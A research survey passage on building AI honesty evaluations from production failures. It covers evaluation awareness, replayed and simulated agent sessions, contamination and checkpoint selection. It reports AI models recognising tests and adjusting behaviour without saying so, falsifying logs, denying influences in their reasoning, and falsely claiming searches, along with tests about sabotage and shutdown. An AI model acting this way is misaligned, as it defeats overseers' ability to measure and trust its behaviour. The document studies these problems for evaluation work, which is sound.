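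When Williams and colleagues read the detector's chain of thought, its judgments seemed to rest largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. The detector classified every SWE-Bench transcript as a test, even though the tasks come from bugs that people reported in real software projects. Real material apparently does little to disguise a test if the evaluator puts it in a standard test format.

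The list of cues may be inaccurate, because models are unreliable at explaining why a prompt looks like a test. Ivanov, who builds realistic alignment tests, noticed in what he calls unstructured observations that a model asked for its reasons twice may cite completely different signs the second time. A more reliable method would be to remove a suspected cue and check whether models recognise the test less often.

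The monitors also rated how much the reasoning influenced the model's decisions. Metagaming averaged 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 100 in real traffic, 0.05 in replays, 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests. Verbalised awareness, rated from 0 to 4, averaged 0.00062, 0.00025, 1.14 and 0.05 in the same four settings, respectively.

These averages include responses with no metagaming. If those scored roughly zero, dividing each average by the prevalence gives the average rating for responses that did contain metagaming: about 67 in real traffic, 66 in replays, 82 in the scheming tests and 96 in the reward-hacking tests. So metagaming is very rare in real conversations, but the monitor still rates its influence as substantial when it occurs. The ratings come from a model reading chains of thought and don't measure how the answers would have changed without the metagaming.

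### Awareness that leaves no trace in the reasoning

The 26.8% rate of verbalised awareness in the scheming tests comes mostly from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and GPT-5.2 mentioned testing in 43.7% of them. Across the other 14 tests, the rate was under 2%. In eight of those, the model never mentioned an alignment test, although the detector classified at least 99.6% of the transcripts from each one as tests.

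One of the eight tests, Lying Devin, produced 250 transcripts. The detector classified every one as a test and the metagaming monitor flagged 19.6%, but the monitor for verbalised awareness flagged none. A developer who relied on that last monitor alone would have thought the test was as realistic as ordinary traffic.

Heidari and colleagues similarly found that a probe's scores barely predicted stated awareness in open-weight models. They sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 score each answer from 0 to 3 for stated awareness. At least 93.9% of every model's answers scored zero. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and GPT-5.4's was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction.

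This result may mean that the models represent the difference between tests and real use without writing about it, or that the probe is a poor measure of awareness. A further experiment, run on only four of the models, gives some support to the first explanation. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards the evaluator side of the direction as it wrote, it more often mentioned being tested, and the average score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The direction is therefore related to awareness, even if it doesn't predict individual answers.

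Visible metagaming can also become less common during training. In a test of whether a model falsifies logs, o3 showed metagaming in 54.9% of samples late in its capabilities training and in 2.7% by release. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its metagaming.

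*Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, reports second-hand that researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace in its reasoning. The post contrasts this with Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of verbalised awareness that Apollo Research had seen and named Apollo in its chain of thought. If models differ this much in what they write down, a fall in verbalised awareness from one model to the next is weak evidence that a test has become more realistic.

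Chains of thought omit other influences too. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was under 40 million. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows its estimate falling from 54 million to 48, then 41, then 36 million, while it repeatedly said it was ignoring the bet. The experiment shows that a model can deny an influence in its chain of thought that a comparison between prompts reveals. It didn't study test recognition, but a developer could look for that influence the same way, by varying how test-like an item looks and comparing the answers.

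Two studies differ on whether changing a test's realism changes how models behave. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong (2025) rewrote test prompts to look more like real use. Deception fell by up to 29%, and the changes in behaviour tracked the changes in a probe's score. Ivanov made a realistic alignment benchmark less realistic and found no change in the models' behaviour.

Xiong's models were more deceptive on the test-like versions, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In a test about falsifying a survey, o3's metagaming increased during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. A recognisable test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, or make no difference.

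### Replayed agent sessions and simulated environments

The evidence from ChatGPT conversations may not apply to agents, which work through long tasks with tools. Ivanov finds chat tests much easier to make realistic than agentic ones. His method for agents, LURE (live-usage replay evaluations), replays realistic agent interactions and adds a test prompt at the end. He claims the resulting tests are indistinguishable from production data.

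*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) provides a partial check on that claim, using a method adapted from LURE's way of measuring awareness. Its tests interrupt an agent's work with a request to shut down. It used 50 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents, from the SWE-chat dataset, and 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview estimated the probability that each transcript came from a test, answering five wordings of the question.

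| Source | Average score before the shutdown request | Average score with the request |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (real sessions) | 0.430 | 0.788 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.973 | 0.975 |

The real sessions looked less like tests than the benchmark runs, both before and after the request, but the request removed most of that advantage. The request stood out more when it came early in a session (average score 0.85) than near the end (0.74), when the judges had read more of the original work.

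The scores are not calibrated probabilities. In a separate collection of labelled transcripts, genuine deployment transcripts averaged 0.807, slightly more than the real sessions with the request added, so by that standard the modified sessions still look ordinary. But the deployment transcripts may have been quite different in kind from these sessions. The increase within the same sessions when the request was added, from 0.430 to 0.788, is therefore better evidence that the request is a clue.

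A failure-derived item can avoid this problem by ending with the real user's message. Adding a question to the ferry conversation, such as "Did you really search, or did you make that up?", would probably reintroduce the problem.

Other researchers simulate the whole environment. In the testing tool Petri, one language model plays the user and supplies the results of tool calls for the model under test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that Petri's transcripts were often unrealistic. For example, the model running the test invented suspiciously convenient tools or returned obviously fake results. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore studied the requests that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sends and copied the agent's tools and its way of managing context.

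To check the new environment, the researchers summarised the tasks in their colleagues' real Claude Code sessions and ran the same tasks in simulation. They showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

In the same environment, however, the models could tell that scenarios offering a chance to sabotage safety research were tests. Souly and colleagues explain the difference by separating awareness caused by the environment from awareness caused by the task. Better tools and user messages reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable when a test concerns a high-stakes situation that models rarely meet in real use. Across the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3%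 with it.

The argument for using real conversations where they exist is strong. If a user's request makes a model suspect a test during replay, it would presumably have done so in production too, so the replay still represents how the model behaves with that user.

Removing visible signs of awareness is less reliable. Petri lets the model running a test go back to an earlier point and try again, which it often does when the tested model mentions being tested. The final branch may then contain no mention of testing only because the branches that did were abandoned. Ivanov found that Petri's measures against awareness reduced verbalised awareness, but models still classified the transcripts as tests when asked directly. A developer who dropped every item on which a model mentioned a test could likewise wrongly conclude that models did not recognise the remaining items as tests.

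The best evidence on tool use in replayed conversations is still a test of the tool simulator built by Williams and colleagues. With all four aids, the simulator fooled the judge, a prompted version of GPT-5.4, 49.5% of the time. The real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the judge could have used differences in the models' style as well as fake tool results, but it still did no better than guessing.

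That result is impressive, but the researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds while also strengthening the judge. A judge looking for different signs might do better. The test also measures what a judge detects afterwards, whereas a model under test can call another tool to check its surroundings, and the simulator has to stay consistent with everything it has already returned.

### Why selected failures may look more like tests

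The replayed ChatGPT conversations were a random sample of GPT-5.2's own recent traffic, so they were not selected for failure and had little time to become dated. They are good evidence that a model can fail to recognise replayed real conversations as tests, but they don't show whether this also holds for a set built from production failures.

Selecting for failures could raise the detection rate. Williams and colleagues observed, anecdotally, that when the detector mistook real traffic for a test, the user was usually testing the model informally or asking for help with a school assignment. Both kinds of conversation are probably more common among logged failures than in ordinary traffic. People who test a model like to give it trick questions, and they tend to share the ones that work. Students can often check an answer against a textbook or a mark scheme, so homework should be common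 among the errors that users flag.

Selecting for failures could greatly change the share of conversations that look like tests. If the 5.38% of conversations that look like tests produced failures three times as often as the rest, they would make up 14.6% of a failure-derived set. Their share would be 22% if they failed five times as often, and below 3% if they failed half as often. These ratios are invented, since nobody seems to have published a detection rate for a failure-derived set.

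How a developer filters the set also matters. The model debate in *UXBench Pro* favours challenging requests that separate stronger systems from weaker ones. Exam writers look for the same qualities, so the requests that pass this filter may be the ones that most resemble an exam.

Test recognition may be less of a problem for dishonesty than for factual error. Models usually make false claims of background work when a user asks for a report or slides, and falsely claim to have run a search when a user asks something practical, such as when a ferry leaves. Few such requests look like exam questions. The case is less clear for concealed uncertainty, because it is likely to occur in answers to hard factual questions, which are also a standard test format.

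Developers can keep test-like items. A student's homework question is a real use of ChatGPT, and a model that conceals its uncertainty there misleads a real person. But an overall score would depend too much on how the model behaves when a conversation looks like a test. Reporting separate results for items that the detector classifies as tests and those it doesn't would reveal this. If a candidate model improved only on the items classified as tests, the developer would have good reason to doubt the improvement.

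### How a frozen set could become recognisable

A test set that looks natural when the developer builds it may look less natural later, and dates are the simplest clue. The company's instructions to the assistant may include the date, such as November 2025 for the ferry conversation. If the developer keeps that date, a newer model may have been trained on data from after it. If the developer changes the date to June, the rest of the conversation may no longer fit, since a user in June is unlikely to ask urgently about Sunday boats in November. How much such mismatches help a model recognise a test is unknown.

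Tool formats change too, and an old prefix may contain calls to a search tool under a name the company no longer uses. Even such small traces can affect a model's judgment. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that their testing software had inserted tags, visible only in the raw requests, into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text.

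Wang and colleagues studied another clue found in every replay on a new model, the earlier assistant turns that the tested model did not write. They first found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it would choose indie or blockbuster games. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into its reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of its previous text had come from elsewhere.

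Claude Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were placed, and never disowned text it had written. The published breakdown implies that the 9% figure is for insertions into earlier turns, the case closest to a replay. With more elaborate prompting, the model could detect up to 95% of the insertions into its reasoning, so the lower figures are partly due to how the researchers asked.

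A model may also react to a turn it didn't write without recognising that the turn isn't its own. In 28% of the cases with an altered earlier turn, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference while still claiming to have written the altered text. In a replay, that could look like an honest correction. If the ferry item includes the predecessor's false claim, a candidate might drop the claim because it would have answered differently from the start. The candidate may deserve some credit, but the item won't show whether it would retract a false claim of its own.

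Models varied widely in how well they recognised their own realistic transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 could tell its own coding sessions from those of other models but was near chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. This is a problem for replays of ChatGPT conversations, because GPT-5.2 may notice that it didn't write the earlier replies. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were also more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Some models might therefore think they didn't write a prefix just because it contains a failure.

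A model can recognise that another model wrote earlier turns in a conversation without recognising that it is being tested. When a company replaces the model behind a chat assistant, users can continue their old conversations, so the new model presumably receives its predecessor's text in ordinary use too. Earlier turns from another model would be a stronger clue to a test if that model had been out of use for years.

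The only direct evidence from a newer model is reassuring but limited. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 and forecast verbalised awareness in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses. The rate in GPT-5.4's real traffic was 2.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 10.3 by the same measure, so the replay correctly predicted a steep fall. But 2.2 per 100,000 is only about 15 responses in a sample of 700,000, and verbalised awareness is the measure most likely to miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. The replayed conversations were also only six weeks to three and a half months older than the traffic they were meant to predict.

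None of these studies measures how often successive generations of models recognise the same set of real conversations as a test. The claim that such a set stays unrecognised for longer than a hand-built test is therefore untested. GPT-5.2 already recognised nearly all the other tests in OpenAI's comparison, so their recognition rates could hardly rise further. Replayed conversations start with a clear advantage, but nobody has measured how quickly it shrinks, or whether it shrinks faster once developers have trained later models on the same failures.

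## How training and repeated use contaminate a failure set

A developer who finds the ferry conversation can put it in the test set, or train the next model on it so that the model stops claiming searches it never ran. If the developer does both, the next model will probably pass that test item, but the developer will learn little about whether the model would make the same false claim when another user asks about a bus.

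A test set built from production failures can lose its value in at least four ways, the most obvious being training on its items.

| Route | What happens | Does a private set prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared logs | The developer takes training data and test items from the same conversations | No |
| Training on relatives | The developer repairs a failure with examples that closely resemble the test items | No |
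| Checkpoint selection | The developer tests several versions of a model on the set and releases the best scorer | No |
| Leaks | Test items, or transcripts of models answering them, reach the public web and then later training data | Partly |

Keeping a failure set private stops outsiders from seeing it, but doesn't prevent the problems in the first three rows of the table, which happen inside the company that owns the set.

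### Training and testing on the same logs

Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement. OpenAI says GPT-5.4's training data includes information that users provide, so the test conversations could overlap with the training data. Williams and colleagues explain which traffic they excluded and how OpenAI removed identifying details, but they don't say whether OpenAI kept the sampled conversations out of training.

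Williams and colleagues' results provide a rough check on how much this could matter. They replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, which OpenAI could have used to train GPT-5.4, and on conversations from after GPT-5.4's release, which OpenAI could not have used. If training on the older conversations had taught GPT-5.4 to behave well in them, its failure rates there would be lower. They estimate that with a perfect replay environment, their largest remaining forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That error includes any effect of training as well as changes in what users asked for. It isn't negligible, but it is far smaller than the 21-fold error for calculator hacking.

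This check used a representative sample, which developers have no special reason to train on, so the effect could be larger for a set built from failures.

Exposure can also raise or lower a score. A model that learns to imitate the unedited ferry conversation learns to lie about searching. If the developer replaces the false answer with an honest one, or penalises the false one, the model learns not to. Knowing that a conversation was in the training data is therefore not enough to tell whether it raised or lowered the failure rate.

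Excluding the test conversations from training would help, but a developer may still train on near-copies of them because other users ask the same things. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Of the December 2024 prompts the researchers received, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, and 9% had at least a very close match. Arena users like puzzles and trick questions, so ordinary assistants may see less repetition.

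OpenAI gives the clearest disclosure of shared data, stating that GPT-5.4's prompt-injection tests were splits of its training data. A split is often a portion set aside, so the model may not have trained on the exact test items, but the attacks came from the same collection. GPT-5.4 improved on attacks through email services and got slightly worse on attacks through function calls, so training on similar data does not guarantee a better score. A developer could use one sentence to disclose the same information about a test set built from production failures.

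### Training on close relatives of the test items

A developer can train a model to stop claiming searches it never ran without using the ferry conversation. A language model could write a thousand similar requests about trains, museums and pharmacies, and the developer could reward the next model for searching or admitting that it hasn't. A check for copied text would find no overlap with the test set.

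It is natural to train a model on a skill and then test it on the same skill, as happened with GPT-5.4. OpenAI trained the model to undo its own changes after long agent sessions while leaving simulated users' work alone, and then reported that it did much better than earlier models on tests of that skill. The improvement may well be real, but OpenAI does not describe how closely the training sessions resembled the tests, so readers can't judge how far it extends to other situations.

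Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how training on such relatives affects a score. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They split each of several tests in half, trained a small open model, Olmo 3, on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related test. The table shows its accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

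| Training data | Half used for training | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks mostly helped with the tasks the model had seen, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates of the same tasks improved all three scores, as real learning would. Training on one half of MuSR helped equally with the other half but not with the related test. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at this test's kind of problem but not at the broader skill. The evidence that the broader skill didn't improve is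 weak, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the related test.

When the researchers added four semantic duplicates of each chosen MuSR problem per 10,000 training examples, three small models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the unchosen half of the problems than they did after clean training. In Olmo 3, about half of that difference came from the clean model getting worse.

Standard filters removed few such duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues took the duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data and ran several developers' published filtering methods on them. The best single method removed 6.5% of the duplicates of competition programming problems, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. Combined, they removed 0.6% of the duplicates of MBPP problems.

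These experiments concern reasoning and code. Singh and colleagues provide the closest evidence for tests made from user conversations. Most of the study's lead researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Chatbot Arena. The team trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They tested each version on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o to judge its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively. Their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

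Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena, which is a fair concern when people treat the leaderboard as a measure of general quality. But a company whose customers resemble Arena users would have made a better product for them, and practice at conversation was unlikely to help with a multiple-choice exam. The same ambiguity applies to honesty. Training on invented searches fixes the problem if it makes a model honest about searches in general, so the developer has to find out whether the improvement extends to requests unlike those in training.

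### Choosing the checkpoint with the best score

Developers usually have many checkpoints, or versions of a model saved during training, to choose from. Choosing one by its score on a failure-derived set inflates that score, even if no model ever trains on an item from the set.

Suppose the set has 500 items and the developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints, each with a true failure rate of 20%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of

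√(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 1.79 percentage points.

If the 20 scores vary independently, the lowest will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations below the true rate. The developer can therefore expect the best checkpoint to score about

20 − 1.87 × 1.79 ≈ 16.7%.

If 20 checkpoints each have a true failure rate of 20%, the one that does best on a 500-item set will fail about 83 items instead of 100. This looks like an improvement of one sixth, but that checkpoint would still fail 20% of new items, like the others. With 100 checkpoints, the lowest measured failure rate would be about 15.5%. A larger set reduces this bias, so with 2,000 items the best of 20 checkpoints would fail about 18.3%.

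Real checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same items, which also reduces the bias. If the correlation between their scores is *ρ*, the expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 20 would score about 17.6%, and at 0.9 about 18.9%.

Checkpoints also differ in quality, so selection can find a better model. If their true failure rates also had a standard deviation of 1.79 points, the winner would score about 15.3% but have a true rate of about 17.6%, and the developer would overstate the gain by a factor of two. Selection doesn't lower the old model's measured failure rate in the same way, because the developer released that model before building the set from its failures.

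Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Chatbot Arena by entering two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained several places without improving its model. They also counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4.

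The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one half of the failures and report its score on the other half. But the reserved half develops the same problem if the developer keeps checking it and changing the model in response. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a reusable holdout designed for this situation.

The method, called Thresholdout, lets the developer test anything on the working half but consult the reserved half only through a program. The program compares the model's failure rates on the two halves. If the rates are close, it reports only that, and if they are far apart, it returns a figure with random noise added. The developer learns so little from each query that it is hard to tune a model to the reserved items. The number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the reserved half,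 provided the program doesn't report too many mismatches.

A related argument applies to an even simpler rule, where the developer learns only whether each candidate passed. There are at most 2^*k* possible sequences of *k* such answers, so if a misleading score has probability *β* for a model chosen in advance, its probability for a model chosen in light of the answers is at most 2^*k* × *β*. With 500 reserved items, the chance that a score overstates the performance of a model chosen in advance by 10 points or more is at most e^(−10), or about 0.0045%. After ten pass-or-fail answers, the bound is 1,024 times larger, about 4.6%. After 20 answers, it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything, though the set may still give accurate scores because the bound covers the worst case.

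Results from two well-known tests suggest that training and repeated use usually do less harm in practice than in the worst case. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on ImageNet for years before others collected the new photographs for ImageNet-v2. Accuracy fell on the new photographs, partly because of the selection bias described earlier, but the models that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one too. In 2024, researchers wrote new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a heavily used test. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models did about as well as on the originals.

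This history is reassuring about repeated testing, but it is weaker evidence about a set of a few hundred failures that the developer is actively trying to eliminate. The reusable holdout doesn't solve that problem, because if the developer trains on examples related to items in both halves, the two failure rates will fall together and Thresholdout will find them close.

### Leaks and the audit of SWE-bench Verified

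The user who asked about the ferry has her own copy of the conversation and can post it online. Users are probably most likely to share the strangest and funniest failures, which a developer might also want in a test set. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that run their own models can collect every prompt Chatbot Arena sends them. These companies could also collect the prompts in a private test that an outside evaluator sends to their models.

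Deleting the leaked text from later training data may not be enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can remain after a developer removes the exact questions.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports in 12 public software projects, is the best-documented case of a recurring test spoiled by exposure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting results on the test. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

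The audit found two separate problems, faulty tasks and contamination. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. In 59.4% of these tasks, the tests or the description had serious flaws. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the whole set, so a model with no prior knowledge of the tasks would struggle to score much above 84%.

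Those faults helped expose the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that wasn't specified in the description. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different approaches to draw out memorized details. A separate judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away the answer. All three models could reproduce parts of the original fix or description for some tasks, and Gemini could recite details of both from only a task's ID. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that had been in their training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

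A private honesty set differs from SWE-bench Verified in how it can become contaminated. SWE-bench Verified's programming tasks and their reference solutions, which a model can memorise, were public from the start on sites that many developers use for training data. The ferry item has no reference solution, since a model can pass it by searching or by saying in any words that it hasn't searched. Questioning a model about the item might reveal that it had seen the conversation, but not whether it had learned a general habit of honesty from it. Contamination of a private set is also more likely to come from deliberate attempts to fix the failure than from accidental exposure.

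The 31 near-impossible tasks suggest a useful trick. A developer could keep in an honesty set a few items on which the grader is known to wrongly fail honest answers. If a candidate model starts passing them, it has probably learned what the grader rewards.

Replacing a contaminated test doesn't guarantee a sound one. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor because it showed fewer signs of contamination. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

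### Telling a real repair from a memorised one

A developer who knows that a failure has influenced training can still test how far the repair extends, for example by writing a paraphrased twin of each item, with the same structure but different wording and details. The twin of the ferry item might ask whether a mountain bus runs on a public holiday. A candidate that searches for the ferry but falsely claims to have searched for the bus has probably memorised the original. Passing both is less conclusive, because a developer who trained on paraphrases may have included something like the bus item. A written twin may also look more like a test than the real conversation did, and a model that detects this could behave better as a result.

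New failures avoid both of these problems. After a developer stops collecting training data for a candidate, the old model keeps answering users until the candidate is released. Any searches it invents in that period come from real conversations that can't be in the candidate's training data. But GPT-5.2 lied about tools in only 65 of every 100,000 responses, so finding 500 cases would mean grading about 770,000 responses, even with a grader that missed none.

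The developer can then compare the candidate's failure rates on the old and new items. The new items might be harder, so the old model should answer both groups again as a reference. In this invented example, each group has 500 items.

| | Failure rate on old items | Failure rate on new items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, fresh run | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
| Candidate | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

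The test statistic is the candidate's gap minus the old model's gap:

*D* = (25 − 10) − (44 − 40) = 11 points.

The candidate improved by 30 points on the old items but 19 on the new ones. The 19 points are the better estimate of the repair, and the other 11 appear to be specific to the conversations the developer already had. If the four rates vary independently, the standard error of *D* is about 3.9 points, so the 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 items in each group, the standard error would be 6.2 points and the same result would be inconclusive. A developer therefore needs several hundred items of a single type of failure, and most types won't produce that many quickly.

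A small value of *D* is harder to interpret. In the MBPP experiment with exact copies, Spiesberger and colleagues found a 14-point gap between the tasks the model had trained on and the others, which this method would detect. In the MuSR experiment, the gap was under one point, even though the improvement did not seem to carry over to a related test. Similarly, training on invented timetable searches could reduce failures equally on old and new timetable requests without reducing other false claims.

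Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related test alongside the main one, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. For the ferry item, the related test could contain conversations in which the old model falsely claimed to have opened a document or run a calculation. If the candidate improves on new timetable requests but not on these conversations, the developer has made it more honest about timetables, which helps users who ask about ferries, but can't claim that it has stopped lying about its tools.

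## How changes in users, tools and graders make a failure set go stale

The ferry conversation can go stale as a test item even if the developer never trains on it or uses it to choose a checkpoint. Users may stop asking for timetables and start asking the assistant to book the crossing. The ferry operator may replace its web page with a service that the assistant can query directly. The developer may decide that an assistant must name the source of every departure time, or a new grader may judge the same answer differently. Each of these changes affects the item's score or what the score means, even if the model is as honest as before.

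### Changes in what users ask

When users change, a representative sample no longer matches the traffic, so forecasts based on it become less accurate. A failure-derived set consists of fixed conversations, so its score doesn't change with the users, but the set covers requests that fewer people make.

Williams and colleagues provide some evidence of how quickly traffic changes. They compared how much each failure rate varied from week to week under the same model with how much it changed from one model to the next. The median weekly variation was larger than the median change between adjacent models, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

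Users were probably not the only cause of the weekly variation, because OpenAI also updated its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives the assistant, while each model was in use. Weekly counts also vary by chance. The GPT-5.1 sample contains about 50,000 conversations a week, so a failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 would appear about five times a week on average, but often three or seven times. Even so, a developer who collects failures over a single week risks building a test around that week's requests and system prompt.

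A second analysis separates the effect of old conversations from the effect of an unrealistic replay. Let *r*(5.4→5.2) be GPT-5.4's failure rate when it answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, *r*(5.4→5.4) its rate when it replays its own traffic, and *r*(5.4) its rate in production. Then

*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The left side is the full forecasting error. The first factor on the right compares old and new prefixes in the same replay environment, so it measures the effect of using old prefixes. The second compares replay with production on the same traffic, so it measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can cancel, so if old prefixes doubled the estimated rate and a poor environment halved it, the forecast would show no error.

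The error on calculator hacking was 21-fold. Old prefixes alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Prefixes a few months old seem to cause fairly little error, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that this would hold if models suddenly gained new abilities to act.

WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they allow a test over a longer period. Williams and colleagues used them to estimate failure rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

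Old conversations can reveal failures that are new to a later model. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking, which was new with that model, about as often on older prompts from WildChat as in production.

Sheahan and Carroll report raw error factors about 37 times larger for the six categories linked to tool use than for the other categories. Most of the six concern honesty. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. An error factor can't be below 1, so if the six averaged 37 or more, all eight would average at least 28. The two figures probably come from different ways of averaging, and a few extreme cases may account for most of the larger one. WildChat clearly does worse on tool-related failures, but the 37-fold figure is not a reliable measure of how much worse.

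WildChat differs from current traffic in more than age. Its users agreed to publish their conversations, so they may never have resembled ordinary ChatGPT users. The earlier replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most of the conversations are short. Isolating the effect of age would require a recent sample from the same kind of users.

### Changes in tools and instructions

When an assistant gains a new tool, a response that used to be dishonest can become honest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that counts a promise of background work as unsupported only if the assistant has no mechanism for keeping it. If the developer later gives the assistant a scheduler, "I'll send you the report at six" may be an honest answer, but a grader given only the old list of tools would still fail it.

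Changes in the model's settings matter too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports safety results at the lowest reasoning setting each model has in deployment, because that setting covers the vast majority of use. If the usual setting later changes, the developer has to choose between a score at the old setting, which describes a version few people use, and a score at the new one, which mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the setting.

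Making a replay more realistic can also make its results hard to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI changed its replay pipeline so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for that model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it therefore replayed the same kind of GPT-5.5 traffic with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the new environment. Concealed uncertainty was 10% less common with the new model, and misrepresented work completion was about 30% less common. OpenAI did not correct these results for testing several categories at once.

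Comparing two models' replays cancels the effect of a fault in the environment if the fault multiplies both failure rates by the same factor, but not if it affects one model more. For example, if the candidate searches more often than its predecessor, a poor simulation of the search tool will affect more of the candidate's answers.

Such faults have become smaller but have not gone away. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment, and several of the misalignment errors were too large to be noise. The tool simulator for coding sessions also looked less convincing than before, as the GPT-5.6 Sol judge mistook simulated sessions for real ones 42% of the time, down from 49.5% with the GPT-5.4 judge. The simulator may be no worse, since a stronger judge may notice more. But if so, a replay environment that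 is realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next.

### Changes in what counts as a failure

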